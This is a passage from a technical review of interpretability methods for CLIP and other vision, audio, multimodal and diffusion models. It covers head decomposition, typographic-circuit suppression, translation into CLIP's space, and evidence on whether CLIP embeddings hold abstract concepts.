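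They applied the same procedure to two other datasets, with less convincing results. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blonde hair without being misled by eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding alone had already brought it to 74.9%. Removing the eyeglasses directions also widened the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, from 3.2 points after rebuilding to 7.5.

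The third dataset, iWildCam, contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, sorted into 182 classes. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8% after the removal of directions linked to the cameras' locations. But macro-recall, the share of each class's pictures that the model recognises, averaged over classes, was only 0.006. A model that gave the same answer for every picture would score 1/182, which is also about 0.006. The higher accuracy could therefore come from the model putting more pictures into a common class, so it is no evidence that the removed directions represented location. Papers that report an improvement in accuracy after an edit should also report accuracy per class.

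### Suppressing the heads that respond to writing

CLIP learned from web images, many of which contain writing, and a written word can override the rest of a picture. If someone writes "Goose" over a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the image as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched five OpenCLIP models for the attention heads responsible.

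They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on the heads in the last fifth of each model's layers, with a separate encoder for each head so that every feature belongs to one head. They then scored the features in two ways:

- The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the images that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats has similar images and a high score. A feature for writing has images with nothing else in common, so its score is low.
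- The text attribution score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from patches where the researchers had added text, compared with the other patches.

A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads whose clarity was more than one standard deviation below the average of their layer, or whose text attribution was unusually high. They did this by moving all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, so the heads gathered nothing from the picture. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on the object, averaged over the five models. The first column covers ordinary pictures, and the others cover four sets of pictures with misleading text.

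| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix, a trained addition to the prompt | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, an earlier search for such heads | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Heads with low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

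Suppressing the heads lowered performance on ordinary pictures by about one point or less on average, but by 3.3 points in the largest model when heads were chosen by clarity score. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large for a picture without text reduced the 3.3-point drop to 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much suppression harms useful reading, such as recognising a shop from its sign.

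The comparison with random heads is the most thorough of any experiment in this area. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on pictures with misleading text.

| Model | Heads with low clarity | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
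|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads beat all 20 random sets in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. An arbitrary choice of heads would do this in a single model about once in 21 times. Some random sets gained more than 16 points, so with a weaker control, an arbitrary set would have looked like a discovery.

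### A successful removal with a doubtful name

These heads respond to the shapes of writing, whether or not the writing can be read. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the added words with scrambled letter shapes. Ranking the heads by text attribution score gave a similar order with the words and with the scrambled shapes. The rank correlation was 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14, where 1 means an identical order.

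In ViT-B/16, even "letter shapes" may be too narrow a description. A blank or solid border in place of the text predicted the heads' effects almost as well as real words did, so some of these heads may respond to anything along the edge of a picture. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing predicted little. The removal protected both models, so we can't tell from its success which of the two descriptions fits a given head.

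These results can also be compared with TextSpan's, because both teams studied an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on the same data. In head 6 of layer 22, Liu and colleagues found a feature for a coherent group of objects, and TextSpan's sentences for that head are about animals. In head 13 of layer 23, they found features that respond strongly to writing, but TextSpan's top sentences for that head are about museums, collages, portraits and documentary photography. Only "Collage of vintage magazine clippings" suggests print. If the two papers number the heads in the same way, someone using TextSpan's lists to find text-reading heads would probably have missed one of the main ones.

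A related experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why CLIP shouldn't be used to evaluate explanations of itself. They computed the clarity score, which uses CLIP's own embeddings to measure how similar images are, on pictures that each contained one of five words. CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar embeddings, so features for writing appeared coherent. In ViT-B/16, the correlation between a head's score and its measured effect on accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.17, and in ViT-H/14 it fell from 0.28 to zero. When they measured similarity with DINOv2, which learned without captions, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.28.

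The choice of heads mattered less in the image encoders of larger vision-language models. On easy and medium questions about pictures with misleading text, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as removing the chosen ones. On hard questions, removing the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than removing random ones. This comparison used only one random selection of heads.

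### A checklist of failures

Each failure in the table can occur in an explanation that reads well.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The right word is missing, so the nearest one takes its place | Top words share no theme, or the unexplained remainder is large | Remove the top entry and run the method again; examine images with large remainders |
| The label is too broad to be wrong | It also fits sentences drawn at random from the pool | Score random sentences against the label |
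| The label is too narrow, or names the wrong property | The part responds equally to a stripped-down stimulus, such as scrambled letters | Vary one property of the image at a time |
| Several words share one concept | Deleting a word changes nothing | Delete the whole family of related words |
| The word fits the class but not the picture | The list names things that are not visible, such as a hammock at sea | Compare pictures of the same class with and without the thing named |
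| Learned directions have drifted from their names | Accuracy rises while unrelated words appear | Measure the similarity between each direction and its word |
| A good reconstruction owes nothing to the words | Random vectors of the same number do as well | Always report the random baseline |
| Any removal would have helped | Random heads or concepts bring similar gains | Use at least 20 random draws of the same size from the same layers |
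| An edit only shifts predictions towards one class | Accuracy rises but average recall per class doesn't | Report every class or group separately |
| An edit damages other abilities | Accuracy falls on unrelated tasks | Test several attributes, including ones close to the concept removed |
| Later layers compensate for a removed part | Rerunning the later layers gives a smaller effect than ablating the direct contribution | Report both results |
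| The judge shares the model's flaw | Scores change when another encoder measures similarity | Use a judge that learned without captions |
| The label holds only for the images that produced it | The list changes on sketches, X-rays or satellite pictures | Rerun the method on images from the intended use |

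## Explaining models other than CLIP

TextSpan and SpLiCE depend on a text encoder whose vectors can be compared with the image encoder's. Most vision models have no such encoder. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained to classify ImageNet images, and DINO and DINOv2 were trained on images alone. To describe these models in words, researchers have to connect them to language in some other way, and that connection can affect the descriptions.

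| How words reach the model | What needs training | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the model's vectors into CLIP's space | A linear map | Vision transformers, image classifiers |
| Adapt a text encoder to the model's space | The text encoder | Location encoders |
| Use the vectors with which the model chooses its own output words | Nothing | Multimodal language models |
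| Teach a language model to answer questions about activations | The language model | An image generator |

### Translating each component into CLIP's space

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) took the first approach in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They studied DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, with a CLIP model for comparison.

The first task is to split the final embedding into contributions. The formula for CLIP doesn't carry over to every architecture, because Swin computes attention within windows and merges neighbouring patches, and MaxViT includes convolutions. The RepDecompose algorithm avoids deriving a new formula for each model by using the record of operations that the software keeps while the model runs. It starts at the final embedding and works backwards, applying each linear operation to the terms of the sum separately.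 Where an operation adds up patches or joins attention heads, it lists the contribution of each patch or head. It stops at nonlinear operations, but treats layer normalisation as linear by freezing the scale, as is done for CLIP. The result includes only direct contributions and doesn't split convolutional blocks.

They then mean-ablated layers one by one, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated, which suggests those models store the same useful information in many layers. The first few layers contributed little in any model, so the rest of the analysis covers the late ones. This gave 65 components (attention heads and MLPs) for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT.

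The second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map *f* for each component. The mapped contributions should add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image, so training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[1-\cos\Bigl(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda\sum_i \bigl\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\bigr\rVert_F$$

where *c*ᵢ is the contribution of component *i* and *z* is CLIP's embedding. Training needs images but no labels.

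The second term keeps the maps from changing what a component mainly does. Suppose a head's output varies by 2 along a shape direction and by 1 along a texture direction. A map that shrinks the shape direction to a quarter would leave 0.5 for shape and 1 for texture, and TextSpan would then label this a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require the maps to preserve the ranking of vectors by length, including ties, both within a component and between components. Such maps can only rotate or reflect vectors and scale them all by one constant, shared by every component. The second term penalises any departure from this.

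The third part scores how much a component matters for a feature such as "pattern". The user lists some examples ("striped pattern", "spotted pattern"), and the program turns their text embeddings into perpendicular directions. For each direction, it computes the correlation, over many images, between the component's mapped output and the whole mapped embedding. The score is the average of these correlations. Balasubramanian and colleagues prefer a score to a label because many components encoded the same feature, and single components in Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any feature, although groups of them did.

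### Do the labels describe the model or the map?

The map learns to predict CLIP's embedding, so it can attach CLIP's concepts to whatever the other model uses in their place. For example, a DINO head might respond to the texture of sand. Sand helps predict that CLIP will place a picture near "beach", so the best map may send the head's output towards "beach". That label would be a fair guess about the pictures, but it would misdescribe what the head responds to. This can happen just as easily when the map is a rotation.

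DeiT allows a partial check, because its classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with these vectors to get ten class names per component, without using CLIP. They ran it again after mapping the components into CLIP's space, and counted the names that appeared in both lists.

| Map into CLIP's space | Share of matching names | Cosine distance from CLIP's embedding |
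|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| One map per component, with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Ten names drawn at random from 1,000 would match about 1% of the time, so the map preserves something about each component. But even the best version changed more than 80% of the names. Some changes are harmless, such as "filing cabinet" replacing "wardrobe" for a component that responds to furniture and rooms. But the new list for that component also contains "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier", which are unrelated to furniture and rooms. "Snorkel" and "red wolf" also appeared with the unpenalised maps but not in DeiT's own list, so they probably come from the translation.

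In their main test of the score, they ranked components by the score and again by how closely each component's similarity to a text followed CLIP's. The average rank correlation was between 0.68 (DeiT) and 0.85 (MaxViT), where 1 means identical rankings. This test is inconclusive because both rankings use the mapped contributions, so an error in the map would affect both.

In two other experiments, the researchers used the map only to choose components and then worked with the original model. In the first, they added up the components that scored high for one feature and low for the others, and searched for similar images with the unmapped sum. For a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. This is good evidence that DINO, DeiT and Swin contain specialised components, though the researchers published few examples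 and chose the number of components separately for each image.

In the second experiment, on Waterbirds, they mean-ablated the ten components in each model that scored highest for location relative to birds. As before, the gap is the drop in accuracy when a bird appears on the other background instead of its usual one.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap for waterbirds (points) | Gap for landbirds (points) |
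|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 25.2 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 9.4 |
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.3 → 6.8 | 41.4 → 11.3 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 18.5 → 3.3 | 15.0 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.7 → 0.8 | 2.9 → 1.9 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 15.5 → 11.8 | 10.1 → 7.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 16.3 → 12.8 | 19.3 → 12.9 |

All twelve gaps shrank, so the chosen components carry information about the background. However, the experiment did not compare them with random components. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed random heads from a CLIP model, the best of five draws gained 10 points, more than DeiT, Swin and MaxViT gained here.

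The map can therefore find components worth testing, but labels obtained through it need a separate check. One control that takes little compute would be to train the same maps on a randomly initialised network. If that network's components received equally plausible labels, the labels would be weak evidence about the trained model.

### Explaining a classifier's decision with TEXTER

A translated description may also be true of the embedding but irrelevant to the prediction. Text-To-Concept, an earlier method, maps a classifier's whole final embedding into CLIP's space and finds the nearest texts. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduced TEXTER, which first isolates the features behind the decision and then translates them.

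TEXTER first scores each feature with integrated gradients:

$$s_j = z_j\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\!\left(\tfrac{m}{M}z\right)}{\partial z_j}$$

Here *z* is the vector of features, *F* gives the score of the predicted class *c*, and *M* is 100. The formula averages the effect of feature *j* on the class score as all the features grow from zero to their actual values. If the class score is a weighted sum of the features, the result is the feature's activation times its weight. For example, a cushion feature with activation 5 and weight 0.1 would score 0.5, and a whisker feature with activation 2 and weight 3 would score 6, although the cushion is more prominent in the embedding.

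TEXTER then generates a concept image, an artificial picture that activates the six highest-scoring features as strongly as possible. It runs this picture through the classifier and maps the result into CLIP's space. The explanation is the three nearest phrases from a pool of 130. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph. For the cat, the explanation was "whisker spots".

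Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to check whether the classifier gave each concept image the same class as the original photograph. They tried this with the classifier's own neurons as features and with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

| Classifier | Same class, own neurons | Same class, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
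| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Transformers need the autoencoder, while ResNets, the older convolutional networks, do better without it. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing many concepts in each neuron. In the test, six features were enough to produce the class, but the concept image does not necessarily preserve the rest of the prediction. For the ViT, the cosine similarity between the class scores of the original image and the concept image was only 0.44.

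The evidence for the phrases is weaker. TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did, but TEXTER chose its phrases by comparing them with those same images. Text-To-Concept's phrases matched the original photographs better for all five classifiers.

A more independent test used a segmentation model to find the region that each phrase describes. The researchers then added these regions to a blank picture (insertion) or removed them from the photograph (deletion), and measured how the class score changed. TEXTER did best for every classifier. For DINO ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.549 for TEXTER, 0.498 for Text-To-Concept and 0.508 for phrases drawn at random from the pool. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's lead over random phrases was less than 0.01. The photographs often contained several objects, and the pool held phrases for every predicted class, so TEXTER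 may score higher because it chooses phrases about the right object. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can hardly distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both describe the same region.

The pool also limits which mistakes TEXTER can reveal. When one classifier took a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER explained the wrong class with "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", which fits the guess that the classifier mistook twigs for limbs. But most of the available phrases for "stick insect" describe ordinary stick insects. If a classifier relied on a watermark, TEXTER could report it only if one of the language models had listed it.

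### Bringing the text to the model

Betti and colleagues applied SpLiCE to four location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. GeoCLIP had learned to match places with CLIP's embeddings of photographs, so CLIP's text encoder worked without changes. For SatCLIP, Climplicit and CSP-fMoW, they froze the location encoder and adapted CLIP's text encoder to it, using 10.5 million satellite images with known locations and captions written by GPT-4o. The adaptation took about four days for SatCLIP and Climplicit.

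The advantage is that the embedding being explained does not change. The drawback is that the text encoder learns whichever words help predict the embedding, a problem similar to that of the map into CLIP's space. Climplicit learned only from climate data, but a word like "camel" could still end up close to its embeddings of hot, dry places.

The words were plausible for some encoders and places. GeoCLIP gave specific terms for Paris, which people photograph often. For Siberia its top word was "tundra", but the next words were unrelated to geography. SatCLIP's words described general land cover. Climplicit's made some sense for the Sahara but less for Paris and Siberia, and CSP-fMoW's were the hardest to interpret. Betti and colleagues judged the words by eye, and comparing them with land-cover maps would have been a stronger test.

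They also trained sparse autoencoders on three of the encoders. With about 20 active features per place, the autoencoders explained 92% to 99% of the variance in SatCLIP's and Climplicit's embeddings, whereas SpLiCE's word lists reconstructed the embeddings poorly. Some learned features responded to image artefacts around Greenland, which a vocabulary of geographic nouns would be unlikely to cover.

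### Models of sound

CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining) is an audio counterpart to CLIP that places sounds and captions in one space. Audio embeddings can therefore be compared with text embeddings without translation, though a gap between the two remains. Kaushik and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLAP embeddings, named each feature after the nearest of 20,000 common words, and found features for "violin", "reggae" and "jazz". Strengthening one of these features steered music searches towards its concept.

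Guinot, Riou and colleagues found that the nearest-word rule often fails for music (*Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, 2026). They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on the audio embeddings of CLAP and MuQ, another music-text model. For each of 20 common tags, they took the features closest to the tag's text embedding and tested whether a small classifier could detect the tag from those features alone. The AUROC was about 50%, which is chance. Many of the selected features weren't active in music that carried the tag.

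Their alternative chooses features jointly. It searches for a sparse combination that, once decoded, points in the same direction as the tag's text embedding, and it penalizes results unlike real audio embeddings. This raised the detection score to between 65% and 80%, and takes about 20 milliseconds per concept. The method returns a weighted group of features, which suits the data because several features usually stood out for one tag. Playing the clips that activate a feature is therefore a good check on any single-word name for it.

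A text explanation may also be unable to cover most of an audio embedding. *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of directions, one for text and one for audio, along which matching captions and clips vary together. This shared variation fell almost to zero within the first 100 pairs, in embeddings with several hundred dimensions or more. The remaining directions mostly contain variation specific to text or to audio, and words can describe little of the audio-specific variation.

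*AR&D* (2026) names features in audio language models, which answer questions about sound, without comparing directions. One model captions the clips that activate a feature most, and a second summarises what the captions have in common. The name therefore depends on which sounds the captioning model can recognise.

### Attention heads of multimodal language models

*Head Pursuit* ranks a language model's attention heads using the model's own output words, so it needs neither CLIP nor a learned map. Basile and colleagues also applied it to LLaVA-NeXT, which feeds an image encoder's output to a language model, in addition to the text-only experiment described earlier.

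For six image classification datasets, the class names served as the word list. Flipping the sign of the 32 highest-ranked heads severely reduced accuracy on all six, while flipping random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The heads chosen for handwritten digits overlapped with those for house numbers, and flipping either set also hurt recognition of traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Tests on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and a larger LLaVA-NeXT gave similar results.

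Editing heads also changed the captions LLaVA-NeXT wrote. Flipping 16 heads chosen for colour removed nearly all colour words, while the captions' quality score stayed above 80% of the original. For example, one caption changed from a dachshund in a pink sweater to a dachshund in a sweater. Multiplying the output of 32 such heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%. The same edits had similar effects on words for sentiment and quantity.

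These are the best-controlled results outside CLIP, with ten random sets of heads in each comparison. But the labels describe which words a head promotes, which isn't necessarily what the model represents. After the edit, LLaVA-NeXT may still represent the sweater as pink but not mention it. Asking it to pick the pink sweater out of several would show whether the information was lost.

### Image and video generators

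Lin and colleagues' 2025 survey called generators underexplored, and researchers still do not appear to have used TextSpan to label the parts of an image or video generator, or SpLiCE to describe its activations. This is partly because a diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, so it has no single final embedding to split into contributions. Basile and colleagues left image generation to future work.

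Most existing tools are narrower in scope. ConceptAttention shows where in a picture a given word applies. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) ranks a generator's heads by their relevance to a chosen concept, and finds that maps from the top 20–25% outline the object better than maps from all heads. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) studies Janus and Muddit, two models that can read and generate images. It measures how much each head's activations differ between the prompt and a negative prompt. This shows how strongly a head responds to the prompt, but not which property it handles.

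The closest work to open-ended description is *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), in which Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which replace placeholders in the language model's input. They trained on 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 generated pictures. Some questions could be answered from the prompt ("What is the person repairing?"). Others were about details settled only during generation, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt named no colour.

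They trained one such reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28. All three answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model given a preview of the unfinished picture. The readers did poorly without activations or with activations from another picture. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already readable at step 6, while textures, clothing and colours became clearer later.

These controls show that the answers depend on the activations, but not how. The reader could recover the prompt from the activations and then guess what such pictures usually contain. No comparison model was given only the prompt, so the controls can't rule this out. This is the same problem as with sand and beach, except that the reader is far more flexible than a linear map.

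Yamamoto and colleagues therefore also tested whether the reader could identify components that affect the picture. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and used the reader's answers to rank 1,375 attention and MLP components. Then they replaced the outputs of the top components with their outputs from the other picture. The table shows how often the attribute changed to match the other picture, as judged by a language model.

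| How the components were chosen | 4 replaced | 8 replaced | 16 replaced | 32 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| With the vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| With the trained reader | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The ranking is clear evidence that a component is influential, but weaker evidence that it is specific to one attribute, because the two prompts differed only in that attribute. A component that carried all the information about the picture would also rank high, and the MLPs in the first few blocks ranked high for every attribute. Replacing components between pictures that differ in several attributes would show whether only the intended attribute changes. The researchers trained on one generator with one random seed, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

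Work on video generators has barely begun. *EraseSAE* (September 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of text-to-video models and uses its features to remove unwanted concepts from the output. According to the paper, nobody had studied sparse autoencoders in such models before. GRACE's video experiments concern models that interpret clips rather than generate them. Describing in words what a part of a video generator does would require adapting one of these methods, probably by captioning the clips that activate the part most and then intervening on the part to check the description.

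## Whether CLIP's embeddings contain abstract concepts

If CLIP's image encoder discards a property, no vocabulary or learned direction can recover it from the embedding. The 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues gave physical laws as its example of an abstract concept, but "abstract" has at least four meanings, and CLIP handles some better than others.

| Meaning | Examples | Why an image embedding might lack it |
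|---|---|---|
| Not perceivable | Justice, loneliness | A camera records only outward signs, such as a courtroom or a tearful face |
| General | Animal, tool | The members of the category look different from one another |
| Relational or law-like | Support, gravity | It depends on how things are arranged or would move, not on which things are present |
| Schematic | A silhouette that stands for a person | The picture lacks the colour and texture of the thing it depicts |

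Information about an abstract concept could be absent from a CLIP embedding, weakly present, or present but not matched to text. A linear probe can help distinguish these cases. If it detects a property that comparisons with text miss, the property is present but not matched to text, and TextSpan and SpLiCE would miss it too. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because it rules out only information that a linear classifier could detect.

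### Concrete and abstract words in the matching score

Psychologists measure concreteness by asking people to rate how much a word refers to something they can perceive. The most widely used ratings run from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) compared these ratings with how much each word contributes to CLIP's similarity score for an image and its caption.

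Their method computes the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change if each coordinate of an attention layer's output changed slightly. For each word, it multiplies the vector that the layer takes from that word by this gradient and by a weight for the attention the word receives, then sums the results over the last eight layers of the text encoder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues rescaled the values so that the most important word in each caption scored 1, then averaged them for each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of MSCOCO captions.

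More concrete words had higher importance, and concreteness explained 32% of the variance in importance (r ≈ 0.57). Some of this trend probably comes from grammar. The most frequent words in captions include "of" and "with", which have low concreteness ratings and would matter little to any system that matches images with captions. Repeating the analysis with nouns alone would be a stricter test.

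Concrete words might also matter more because CLIP saw them more often. CLIP's training data isn't public, so the researchers counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found no obvious relationship between frequency and importance. But a word that is common in articles can be rare in captions. *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts* (Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2024) looked for 500 photographs tagged with each of 1,000 nouns in a large Flickr collection. It found enough for 463 of the 500 concrete nouns but only 151 of the 500 abstract ones. If CLIP's captions follow the same pattern, frequency may still explain part of the effect.

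The result also covers only words in captions that describe visible scenes. A word like "justice" hardly ever appears in MSCOCO, and a word can have little effect on the score even if the image embedding contains the corresponding property. So the study shows that CLIP's matching relies on concrete words, but it doesn't establish what the image encoder stores.

### Searching for "working class life"

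Image search tests abstract phrases more directly. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, cite a fivefold drop in Recall@1 from caption-like queries to conceptual ones. The figure comes from Rodriguez, Tavassoli and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Performance of Text-to-Image Retrieval Models Generalize Beyond Captions-as-a-Query?* They summarize their own results, across several models and measures, as up to four times better performance on descriptive queries than on conceptual ones.

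ConQA is a dataset built from 43,000 photographs. Its 30 descriptive queries name things in the picture ("people chopping vegetables"), while its 50 conceptual queries name no objects or only general ones ("working class life"). HyperAI reproduces the scores on two leaderboards, *Image Retrieval On Conqa Descriptive* and *Image Retrieval On Conqa Conceptual*. BLIP, BLIP-2 and NAAF are other models that match images with text.

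| Model | Recall@1, descriptive | Recall@1, conceptual | Recall@10, descriptive | Recall@10, conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.7% | 12.2% | 65.5% | 36.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 20.7% | 8.2% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| BLIP | 20.7% | 4.1% | 62.1% | 40.8% |
| NAAF | 13.8% | 4.1% | 44.8% | 16.3% |

BLIP's Recall@1 fell fivefold from descriptive to conceptual queries, but CLIP's fell by a factor of only 1.7. Even BLIP's figure rests on very few queries. The percentages fit whole numbers of successes among 29 descriptive and 49 conceptual queries, which would mean that BLIP ranked a relevant picture first for six descriptive queries and two conceptual ones, and that CLIP did so for six of each. The scores for the top ten results are steadier, and CLIP's success rate on that measure fell by a little less than half.

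*ConQA* used CLIP's ViT-B/32 to find the first relevant pictures for each query, according to its project page. This was difficult for conceptual queries, so the researchers searched with other phrases instead. They then added similar-looking pictures and asked crowd workers to judge them. CLIP could find pictures of a concept when somebody reworded it, which suggests that the image embeddings contained the concept's visible elements and that the original phrase was a poor match for them. But this procedure favours pictures that CLIP can find, so the dataset may understate how much CLIP misses.

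Sebastian and colleagues measured the two sides separately. They used three collections of historical photographs whose labels come from the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a hierarchy of terms that museums and archives use. For each term they computed two numbers:

- Visual coherence is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the term's photographs.
- Text-image alignment is the cosine similarity between the term's text embedding and the average embedding of its photographs.

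The two measures were almost uncorrelated across terms (correlation −0.03). The table shows how well CLIP retrieved photographs for terms above or below the median on each measure. The score, NDCG@10, is higher when relevant photographs appear near the top of the first ten results, and its maximum is 1.

| Photographs of the term | Label | German colonial archive | Sagarra (Catalan press) | FAIR Photos |
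|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close to them | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
| Similar | Far from them | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| Varied | Close to them | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
| Varied | Far from them | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

In two collections, terms with similar photographs and a distant label, such as "religious holidays", did worst. Sebastian and colleagues explain that a distant label misses every photograph in a tight group, whereas a few photographs in a scattered group land near it by chance. "Elections" and "societies" had both varied photographs and distant labels, so CLIP's embeddings seem to contain only weak information about them.

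However, a tight group doesn't prove that the embedding contains the concept. Photographs of one religious holiday may be similar because one photographer took them on the same day. Objects, people and activities also make up about 90% or more of the terms in every collection, so the study provides little evidence about ideas such as justice.

Training CLIP further on the collections raised the average NDCG@10 from 0.114 to about 0.25. The gains came mainly from better alignment with text, not from tighter groups of photographs. So for many everyday and social concepts, the information is present but not matched to text, and a user can recover some of it by describing the concept in terms of visible things.

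### Emotions and ideas without a visible form

The strongest early evidence that CLIP represents more than objects comes from Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder. To label a neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most, generated new pictures that activated it strongly, and fed the encoder pictures of printed words. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged that 76% were interpretable, 18% combined several unrelated subjects, and 6% were unclear.

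Dozens of neurons responded to emotions. The "happiness" neuron responded to smiles and to the written word "joy". The "surprise" neuron responded to faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to "OMG!". Another neuron responded most to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. Its most negative responses were to sports, exercise and music events. In its summary of the work, OpenAI also describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

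These neurons group things by theme rather than appearance, which an object detector does not do. But text was among their strongest triggers. A neuron's response to a picture of the word "anxiety" shows that CLIP can read the word, but is weaker evidence that CLIP can recognise anxiety in a photograph without text. Goh and colleagues also caution that the neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what the person in the picture feels.

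In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) removed both kinds of cue by leaving out pictures with people or text. They collected 1,544 photographs of homes, offices, shrines, vehicle interiors and other places. Japanese adults rated either how pleasant each picture made them feel (valence) or how strongly it stirred them (arousal). Each picture received about 120 ratings on each scale.

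The researchers then trained a linear regression on embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16, using 80% of the pictures and testing on the rest. Averaged over repeated splits, the regression explained 86.5% of the variance in valence and 80.7% in arousal. This is strong evidence that the embeddings contain information about what makes a room seem pleasant or unpleasant to these raters.

The embedding may contain this concept only as a mixture of visible properties. The researchers found the pictures with search terms such as "derelict", "empty", "colorful" and "illuminated", so much of the variation in ratings could follow from decay, greenery and light. Two other results support this reading. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) reports that models trained on images alone account for most of the explainable variance in people's beauty ratings.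 VisNA Lab's *New Paper out in PNAS* (2025) reports a similar finding by Conwell, Graham, Boccagno and Vessel, that vision models with no training on emotion explain most of the variance in how pictures make people feel. A model can therefore predict such ratings without language or a concept of emotion.

CLIP's embeddings contain information about emotion, at least for emotions with visible signs. Sometimes CLIP also matches this information to text, as when SpLiCE's list for the sad-faced orange included "unhappy" and "depression". Researchers could test whether it does so for rooms by comparing the regression with zero-shot scores for phrases like "a pleasant room" on the same photographs.

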